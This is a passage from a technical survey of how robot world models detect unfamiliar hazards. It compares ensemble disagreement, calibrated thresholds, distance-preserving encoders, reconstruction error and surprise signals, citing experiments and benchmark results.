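In the Jenga replays, the tower, blocks and gripper all resembled the training images, so the encoder could supply an informative latent. The danger came from the arm's next action, such as suddenly pushing a block to one side. Each head had to predict the result of an action that was rare or absent in the training data for that situation. This case therefore does not meet the third premise for a danger to go unpenalised.

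All five premises hold for the spill. Disagreement stays below any threshold high enough to let the robot use dry corridors, so a UNISafe filter would not intervene.

Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on both kinds of problem in *When World Models Lie*. A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements under several filters and counted the failures each one prevented. When the replay suddenly jerked the dustpan, UNISafe still prevented many of the failures because the heads disagreed about this unusual action.

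The researchers then fed the world model images that were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second. Each image was ordinary, but the latent described a past situation. UNISafe's disagreement barely changed in the run they examined, and the filter prevented far fewer failures. Delayed images are a different fault from encoder aliasing, but both give the heads a familiar latent that does not describe the robot's real situation.

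Cao and Bansal got a similar result with a simulated car when they added a slippery zone in which it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The heads kept predicting the usual movement, as they would for a robot on the spill.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent with the latent that the encoder produces from the next image. When the gap grows, the filter evaluates a wider range of possible latents and uses the worst safety value among them. The filter detected the slippery zone in time, but it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it can't prevent an accident that happens at the first wrong prediction.

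UNISafe can also be too cautious. In a simulated task of placing a globe on a shelf beside a vase, Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model or its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but its disagreement crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled.

The heads do not always disagree, even about unusual actions. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on drives that never hit an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the data covered many positions but few steering choices, because only some choices were safe. The model learned to predict almost the same next latent whichever way the car steered. As the researchers moved the steering further from the recorded choices, the model's error grew, but in some situations the heads' disagreement fell. The heads had all learned the same weak response to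 steering.

They also prove how this can defeat a detector that scores the predicted latent:

1. Let d be the distance between the new action and a recorded one. Suppose the real next latent moves by at least m·d and the predicted one by at most L·d, where L is smaller than m.
2. If the prediction error for the recorded action is e, the error for the new action is at least (m − L)·d − e.
3. If the detector's score changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, it rises by at most K·L·d.

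With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, e = 0.05 and d = 1, the error is at least 0.85, but the score rises by no more than 0.1. This assumes that the score depends on the action only through the predicted latent. The evidence for ensembles comes from experiments.

Yu and colleagues used three detectors to filter a controller that chose actions at random, in 200 trials with the simulated car and 50 with a real robot. They repeated the tests with a world model whose training loss required its predictions to depend on the action. The table gives the share of trials without a collision.

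| Detector | Car, ordinary model | Car, responsive model | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, responsive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |
| Distance to recorded latents | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Density model | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |

The ensemble did worst in three of the four columns. The car results are not directly comparable with UNISafe's 96.7%, because this filter looked only one step ahead and had to correct random driving. On the real robot, only the ensemble had a filter that looked further ahead. Yu and colleagues also repeated the block task with a UNISafe-style filter. Failures fell from 24% without a filter to 20% with the ordinary model and 15% with the responsive one, a smaller gain than in the original test.

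These results are consistent with Vakalis's finding that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but not for random actions. Disagreement can flag an unusual action at a familiar latent only if the heads have learned that the action affects the outcome.

### What the calibration covers

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-back examples to limit how often a test gives the wrong answer on new examples of the same kind. For the car, it works as follows:

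1. Take 500 recorded trajectories that the model did not train on.
2. For each trajectory, find the level that 95% of its disagreement values do not exceed.
3. Sort the 500 levels and use the 476th smallest as the threshold.

A new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold on no more than 5% of its steps. The Jenga test used 30 trajectories and 90% instead of 95%. With so few trajectories, the true coverage can easily be five percentage points higher or lower than intended.

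This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, because the calibration uses no hazards from outside the data. If a detector gave every transition a score of 1, the threshold would also be 1. No familiar step would exceed it, so the guarantee would hold, but the detector would never raise an alarm. The guarantee can likewise hold while the detector misses a spill because the heads' disagreement is as low there as on dry floor.

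Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many hazards the threshold catches. In the first car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states caught from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states accepted from 93% to 85%. The calibrated threshold worked well, but the calibration procedure did not guarantee this. Seo and colleagues also considered using each trajectory's highest disagreement in the second step, but in practice this set the threshold too high, so the filter missed too many unfamiliar transitions.

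Mootz and colleagues calibrate on recorded hazards instead, which does limit the miss rate. Limiting it to 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and the limit applies only to new hazards drawn from the same distribution. If nobody has recorded a spill, this method gives no assurance about spills either.

Filtering also changes the data the robot produces. Cao and Bansal note that a fallback policy may take recovery actions that the calibration trajectories lack. The guarantee then no longer applies to the robot's actual behaviour, and false alarms may become more common.

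### Unfamiliar scenes and the halting rule

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it works. A new spill in the corridor would break this assumption, as would a staircase if the recordings contain none.

Besides allowing or overriding an action, one proposed safety filter can make the robot stop and ask a person for help. It does this when the robot's intended action is unsafe and the heads' disagreement about the fallback action also exceeds the threshold. This is useful because a fallback policy that has learned only from familiar scenes may make an unfamiliar one worse.

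The rule was tested on the Jenga robot. When the colour of the target block changed, disagreement about the fallback action stayed below the threshold, and the filter still stopped the operator from pushing the block dangerously. When the scene changed much more, disagreement rose above the threshold and the robot halted. The filter reportedly cannot reliably protect towers with an entirely different arrangement of blocks, but it can detect that they are unfamiliar.

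Heads that share one encoder can therefore disagree on new images as well as new actions, provided that the encoder gives those images unusual latents. The evidence is a few selected examples, without a detection rate. The large changes in these examples affected much of the image, whereas a spill may cover only a small patch. Low disagreement was correct for the recoloured block because the block was harmless, but a small, dangerous change could produce the same low value.

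The first car test offers some further evidence. It covered positions across the whole map, so it presumably included images of the car in places that no recorded drive had reached. The filter caught most of these unsafe states. But the encoder had learned to represent the car's position from every training image, and the new images only showed this familiar object in new places, which is an easier test than an object absent from the training data.

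### A direct test with new hazards

No published experiment appears to have tested an ensemble with a shared encoder on a new hazard and measured both how far the hazard's latent lies from familiar latents and how much the heads disagree. Existing studies each cover part of this test.

The closest evidence on latent distance comes from Mootz and colleagues, who used paired scenes that differed only in the position of a block. But their experiment had no ensemble, and the hazard was not new because blocks were common in the training data.

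In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, a model reconstructed an image of an unseen maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner using the same latent could steer into a real wall. The study did not measure disagreement among heads on the shared encoder, so it is unclear whether disagreement would have flagged the error. It is also possible that the latent was unusual and the decoder still produced familiar walls.

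The halting tests on the Jenga robot record disagreement on new images, but not latent distance. Without both measurements, low disagreement on a new hazard could have two different causes:

| | Heads agree | Heads disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Latent close to a familiar one | Encoder aliasing hides the hazard | The heads respond strongly to a small difference |
| Latent far from familiar ones | The heads extrapolate in the same way | The filter can catch the hazard |

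A direct test could use pairs of images of the same corridor, with and without a spill, and exclude all spills from the training data. For each pair, it would measure the distance between the two latents relative to the usual distance between familiar latents, how much the heads' predictions about driving on disagree, and the actual outcome of driving on. Adding a harmless carpet of the same size would show whether the heads respond to danger or just to any change. The test would need several separately trained encoders, since one might preserve information about the spill by chance while another discards it.

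## Encoders and monitors that keep novelty visible

A builder who wants the delivery robot to notice a spill can change how the existing encoder treats unfamiliar images, or add a monitor that reads the camera image as well as the latent. Neither option requires training several world models or a separate safety encoder. Both can help when the camera records the spill and the encoder loses it, but not when the camera never recorded the danger.

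### Encoders that preserve distance

An encoder preserves distance if similar images get similar latents and different images get different ones. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state this as a two-sided Lipschitz condition:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is the distance between two images, E is the encoder, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit stops a small change in the image from causing a large change in the latent, which helps the network generalise. The lower limit rules out aliasing, because two different images cannot share a latent.

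If the spill darkens 50 pixels of a 64 by 64 greyscale image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the wet and dry images is √(50 × 0.2²), or about 1.41. In the earlier example, the heads could disagree enough only if the two latents were at least 0.2 apart. A K_L of 0.15 would guarantee that separation, since 0.15 × 1.41 is about 0.21. The heads might still extrapolate in the same way, so a large enough penalty would be possible but not certain.

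Researchers usually approximate the condition with spectral normalisation and residual connections. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value throughout training, as *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains. That value is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, so the normalised matrix cannot increase distances, but it can still shrink them to zero. For example, a matrix that keeps one coordinate and deletes another has a largest singular value of 1, yet it gives the same output for all inputs that differ only in the deleted coordinate.

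A residual connection protects the lower side by adding a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes x + r(x). If r changes by at most c times the distance between its inputs, and c is below 1, then:

(1 − c)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + r(x)) − (x′ + r(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.1, ten such layers preserve at least 35% of the original distance, but each layer can change its input only slightly. With c = 0.5, the guaranteed share falls to 0.1%. Loosening the normalisation by raising c makes the network more expressive, but once c reaches 1, the inequality no longer guarantees that any of the distance is preserved.

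This argument also leaves out some parts of real networks, such as batch normalisation layers, which rescale features during training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they normalised them as well. Some designs enforce only the upper limit. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) normalises the last layers of an image classifier and assumes that pretraining has kept the rest of the network from collapsing, an assumption that is in doubt when a robot meets a new hazard.

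### DUE, DDU and later tests

Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined both techniques with a Gaussian process in a method called DUE. It scored 0.958 at telling house numbers from familiar photographs, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.876 for the earlier design it builds on. DUE ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. The two versions again used different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

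Mukhoti and colleagues then showed that the Gaussian process was unnecessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and treats a low density as a sign of novelty. On the house numbers, DDU scored 97.9 out of 100, an ensemble of five networks scored 97.7, and the confidence of a single network scored 94.4. On photographs of unfamiliar classes, which are harder to detect, DDU scored 91.3, the ensemble 92.1 and the single network's confidence 89.4. One network with well-spaced features could detect new images about as well as five networks.

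But a penalty also has to track error, and DDU did this badly. Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates correct predictions from wrong ones as images become more distorted. On corrupted photographs, DDU scored 0.67, below both a single network's confidence (0.78) and an ensemble (0.85). In labeling each pixel of simulated driving scenes in changing light and weather, DDU scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the ensemble scored 0.86. DDU's density is computed from where an image falls in feature space, without using the prediction made there.

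Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the regularisation, using handwritten digits rotated by increasing angles. Stronger regularisation clearly improved the uncertainty estimates only in a method that made the network reconstruct its input, not in the three distance-based methods. They suspect the problem is the distance measure, because pixel-by-pixel distance means little for images.

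Newer evidence is mixed. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on 13 datasets whose correct uncertainty can be calculated. A Gaussian process on spectrally normalised features was one of the two most accurate methods. Most of the others tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed the predictor's own bias, which resembles the shared error that ensemble heads cannot reveal. However, these datasets were tables of numbers, where distance between inputs may be more meaningful than between images.

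In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) tested ensemble heads that shared one frozen image network as their encoder. Adding a loss that discourages the heads from computing correlated features made them disagree much more and somewhat improved detection of house numbers. On familiar images, the variance among the heads' predictions rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for fully separate networks. With two stronger image networks, the detection score rose from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946.

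Gillis and Spadon conclude that extra diversity improves detection when the encoder's features are good, and that good features do not come from two-sided Lipschitz constraints. One of their detectors learns functions that are close to zero on familiar features, so a large output signals novelty. With a small network, it scored 0.223 on house numbers, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than the training classes. The same detector scored 0.792 with a more accurate network. They also point out that diversity among the heads cannot undo feature collapse in the network below them.

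### Distance in pixels and distance in danger

A lower limit on distance conflicts with an encoder's purpose, which is to compress. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If the latent contains 1,024, any continuous encoder must map some different images to the same latent, so it cannot keep every pair apart by a fixed proportion of their distance. It can satisfy the limit only for some kinds of difference, and training determines which ones before anyone knows which hazards will appear.

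Pixel distance is a poor basis for that selection. If a lamp dims and every pixel of the greyscale image darkens by 0.1, the image moves by 6.4, which is 4.5 times as far as when the spill appears. An encoder that preserved pixel distance perfectly would therefore move the latent much further for the lamp than for the spill. A monitor with a threshold low enough to detect the spill would also raise an alarm whenever the lighting changed this much.

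A density estimate can correct part of this by accounting for how much the recorded latents vary in each direction. Suppose that changes in lighting typically move the recorded latents by 6.4, while they vary by only 0.1 in the direction of the spill. The dimmed lamp is then one standard deviation from normal and the spill is 14. The spill now stands out, if the encoder has preserved that direction. But a new carpet might also be 14 standard deviations away, because density measures how rare something is in the data, not how dangerous it is.

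Distance preservation is best suited to visible differences that are absent from the training data, because the ordinary loss does not train the encoder to separate them. It may also preserve visible details that the loss underweights, although the guarantee is weaker for smaller details. If two states produce the same image, d(x₁, x₂) is zero, so the lower limit is also zero and the encoder is not guaranteed to separate them.

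### Comparing the image with its reconstruction

Dreamer's decoder could reveal a spill that the encoder maps to the same latent as dry floor. A deployed robot could decode each latent and compare the result with the camera image. The decoder would produce an image of dry floor, so the water would show up as a difference between the two images. The heads agree because the encoder has lost the spill, which also makes the reconstruction error large.

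Let x be the image of dry floor, x′ the image of the spill and R the single image that the decoder draws for their shared latent. By the triangle inequality:

‖x′ − R‖ ≥ ‖x′ − x‖ − ‖x − R‖

If the typical error on dry floor is 0.01 per pixel, ‖x − R‖ is 0.64, and the error on the spill is at least 1.41 − 0.64 = 0.77, which is above the usual level. If the typical error is 0.03 per pixel, ‖x − R‖ is 1.92 and the lower bound is negative, so the inequality guarantees nothing. When a decoder is blurry, its usual error can therefore be large enough to hide a small hazard.

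Averaging the error over the whole image makes the spill even harder to detect. The spill adds only about 0.0005 to the mean squared error of all 4,096 pixels. If the water fits inside an 8 by 8 patch, it adds 0.031 to the mean squared error of that patch, 64 times as much. A monitor for small hazards should therefore use the highest patch error instead of the image average.

Reconstruction error can also miss unfamiliar inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that an expressive autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, sometimes reproduces them with little error. If the decoder draws the spill accurately, the latent must contain some information about it and so differ from that of dry floor, which gives the heads a chance to disagree. Reconstruction error and head disagreement can still both miss the spill if the latents differ very slightly and the decoder responds strongly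 to the difference while the heads barely respond.

New scenery also produces reconstruction errors. In Lu and colleagues' distraction tests, the decoder often replaced an unfamiliar background with a familiar one, so this monitor would have raised an alarm about harmless changes. The monitor also adds computation, because a deployed Dreamer agent doesn't normally run its decoder.

### The gap between predicted and observed latents

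A recurrent state-space model offers another signal, often called surprise. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior, which uses the new image, and the prior, which does not:

surprise = KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

Surprise is zero when the image leaves the posterior equal to the prior, and it grows as the two diverge. If the encoder maps the spill to dry floor, and the model predicted dry floor, the surprise is near zero. It rises only when the latent contains something the model did not predict, such as the robot sliding sideways.

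| Situation | Heads' disagreement | Surprise | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill ahead, encoded as dry floor | Low | Low | High if the spill is large enough |
| Spill ahead, with its own latent | Probably high | High | Low if the decoder draws it well |
| Robot starts to slip, floor still encoded as dry | Low | High if the latent registers the motion | High if the spill is still in view |
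| Harmless new carpet, encoded as old floor | Low | Low | High |

These responses are expected from how each signal works, and no experiment has measured all of them on the same hazard. The table also shows why reconstruction error cannot replace a judgement about danger, because it responds the same way to the carpet and the undetected spill.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used both surprise and reconstruction error to protect agents from faulty sensors. Surprise in DreamerV3 grew with the intensity of the noise that they added to its inputs. For a robot with several sensors, their method works as follows:

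1. During training, switch off random sensors so that a missing sensor does not itself cause surprise.
2. During deployment, compute the surprise for different combinations of sensors.
3. Choose an action using the combination with the least surprise.

The tests of this method used a driving simulator and navigation tasks that measure safety as well as reward. The faults included glare, blocked views, jitter and delay, but at least one sensor always worked. As more sensors failed, the method's performance fell less than that of the alternatives. When the fault was random noise, the method did about as well as an agent that had trained on such noise.

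With a single camera, the agent has no other sensor to fall back on, so it resets the model's memory and measures how badly the model reconstructs the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that also fails, it ignores the image and continues from its own prediction. In a four-lane driving task, this agent scored highest under every type of noise. The same approach raised the average quality of videos that Cosmos generated from corrupted input by about 7%.

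This response could be wrong for a real hazard. If the spill causes a large reconstruction error, an agent that treats the error as a camera fault would discard the image and continue from its prediction of a dry corridor. If the agent has several sensors, choosing the least surprising combination could remove the only one that detected the water. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a policy could respond to a rejected image with a cautious action such as pulling over, which would suit a spill as well as a broken camera. However, their main tests concern corrupted sensors, not new dangers.

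### Eight detectors on the same faults

*OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) compares several of these signals under the same conditions. A trained agent landed a simulated spacecraft while the benchmark introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered dynamics. Each detector learned from 30 normal flights and then scored 20 flights with each kind of fault. The results below are averages over all nine kinds.

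| Detector | What it measures | Detection score | False alarms when catching 95% | Steps before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Smallest error among an ensemble's sampled predictions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Changes in patterns over a short window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare the data are | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
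| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average, scaled by normal variation | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

A detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each flight had 334 steps left when the fault began, so a detector that never raised an alarm received a delay of 334 steps.

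Prediction error separated faulty flights from normal ones better than disagreement did, with the same general kind of model. But it can be computed only after the outcome is observed, whereas disagreement is available before the agent acts. Prediction error was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because the benchmark set its threshold at the highest error seen in normal validation flights. The autoencoder was not the best detector for any fault.

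Results varied with the type of fault. The best score was at least 0.998 on each of three sensor faults, including random noise. Delayed observations were much harder to detect, with a best score of 0.697, because every delayed reading was an ordinary reading from a moment earlier. Cao and Bansal found the same weakness when they fed a robot old images. The hardest fault to detect was a change in dynamics that appeared only when the agent fired its main engine, with a best score of 0.636.

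The benchmark also exposes a measurement error that could affect other studies. Lyapunov divergence first had a high score of 0.901, but its output rises late in every flight, with or without a fault. Comparing faulty and normal flights at the same time step reduced the score to 0.539.

These detectors take eight numbers as input, including position, speed and tilt, rather than camera images. The results therefore show how the signals respond to faults in measured quantities, but not whether an encoder would preserve information about a visual hazard.

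### Measuring latent distance through the decoder

Changing how one measures distance between latents can also reveal differences without retraining the encoder. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) presented GELATO, an offline method that builds on *MOPO*. Its encoder turns a state and an action into a latent, and its decoder predicts the next state. GELATO measures the distance between two latents by how much the decoder's output changes on the way from one to the other:

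d(z₁, z₂) = inf over paths γ from z₁ to z₂ of ∫ ‖∂f(γ(t))/∂t‖ dt

Here f is the decoder, and the infimum gives the length of the shortest path. If J is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at a point, JᵀJ determines the length of a small step there. The step is longer where the predicted next state changes faster. If two latents are 0.001 apart and the decoder's output changes by 200 per unit of latent distance between them, their distance through the decoder is 0.2.

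The full method uses several decoders and also counts changes in their predicted noise. The penalty for a state and action is the average distance to the five nearest recorded examples. Unlike disagreement, the penalty can stay high when all the decoders agree on a prediction that is far from the recorded examples.

In a small grid world with four rooms, Tennenholtz and Mannor showed that distance measured through the decoder reflected how far the agent had to walk around the walls, while straight-line distance between latents did not. They then compared three penalties on standard simulated robots. The table shows average returns for data from partly trained agents.

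| Robot | GELATO | Straight-line latent distance | *MOPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,676 | 1,320 | 1,202 |
| Walker | 1,269 | 312 | 518 |
| Cheetah | 5,168 | 4,096 | 4,974 |

GELATO beat *MOPO* on seven of the nine datasets and straight-line distance on eight. Its worst result against *MOPO* was on random cheetah data, where it scored 2,560 and *MOPO* scored 4,114. The gains were clearer in simulated driving, where straight-line latent distance was a poor measure. The *MOPO* scores come from its original paper, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gaps. GELATO was about five times slower than a penalty based on the decoder's predicted noise.

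GELATO can help with approximate aliasing if the decoder still responds to the small difference between the latents. It cannot separate identical latents, because the path between them has length zero under any decoder. The output of a decoder trained only on dry floor may also barely change in the direction of the spill, and the distance would then stay small even though the latents differ.

### Making predictions respond to actions

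Sensitivity Shaping, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes the transition model instead of the encoder. It addresses the failure that they found near obstacles, where the model predicted almost the same next latent whichever way the car steered. It adds this term to the training loss:

max(0, g − ‖∂F(z, a)/∂a‖²)

F(z, a) is the predicted next latent, and the derivative measures how strongly the prediction responds to the action. If the squared response is below the target g, the loss pushes it up. Above g, the term is zero, so the loss doesn't push the response any higher.

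The term applies only to recorded transitions that have close neighbours in latent space. Forcing a strong response where data are scarce could amplify errors, because the data there don't determine what the response should be. Yu and colleagues periodically update the set of well-covered transitions, since the latents change as the encoder trains.

The responsive model improved all three detectors tested on a simulated car and a real robot. For the block-pulling task, the researchers also trained a policy and a safety filter inside each version of the model. With the ordinary model, the arm dropped a block in 11.8% of trials and the filter overrode 15% of its actions. With the responsive model, drops fell to 4.7%, but overrides rose to 20% and unfinished trials rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. With a looser threshold, the responsive model did better than the ordinary one on all three measures, with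 drops in 8.5% of trials, 10% of actions overridden and 0.7% of trials unfinished. The two models' policies differed as well as their filters, so the gain does not come from detection alone.

The squared response is summed over all action directions and latent coordinates. Suppose g is 1 and the prediction responds to acceleration with strength 1 but not to steering. The total is already 1, so the loss does not encourage any response to steering. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a strong response can also be wrong.

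This remedy addresses unfamiliar actions in scenes that the encoder represents adequately. If the encoder maps wet and dry floor to the same latent, a more responsive model still makes the same prediction for both. On the real robot, changes in the scene itself caused disagreement that built up over long imagined rollouts. Yu and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### Training encoders to resist small changes

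*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (November 2026) gives the clearest theoretical reason to repair the encoder first. It studies images altered slightly to mislead a world model. Its first theorem is the limit described earlier. If the encoder maps two states with different outcomes to the same latent, no predictor can be accurate for both.

A second theorem proves that for any world model that small alterations can mislead, there is an encoder that makes the model resistant without changing the predictor. If this encoder gives every slightly altered image exactly the same latent as the original, the predictor receives the same input for both, so a model that is accurate on ordinary images is equally accurate on altered ones. The theorem does not prove that training will find such an encoder.

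The experiments support this. The researchers trained encoders to map altered images to the same latents as the originals, and tested four types of world model. The training made all four more resistant to alterations, and planning recovered almost completely in two of them. Before the training, alterations made a third type prefer the wrong actions in most tests, and afterwards they did so in fewer than one in six. The benefits were smaller for the most complex scenes. Training only the predictor to resist alterations helped little or not at all, and made it worse on ordinary images.

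The theorem applies directly to the spill, but the training may not help, because it teaches an encoder to ignore small changes in pixels and the robot has to notice one. A thin film of water might change each pixel by less than the alterations used in training, and the encoder would then learn to give wet and dry floor the same latent. Distance preservation has the opposite effect and tends to keep their latents apart. A good encoder has to ignore some small changes and respond to others of the same size, and pixel values alone do not determine which ones to ignore.

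The theory also assumes that a single image identifies the true state. That assumption failed for Kim and colleagues' hot wax because a colour image does not show temperature, and no constraint on the encoder or error signal from such an image can supply it.
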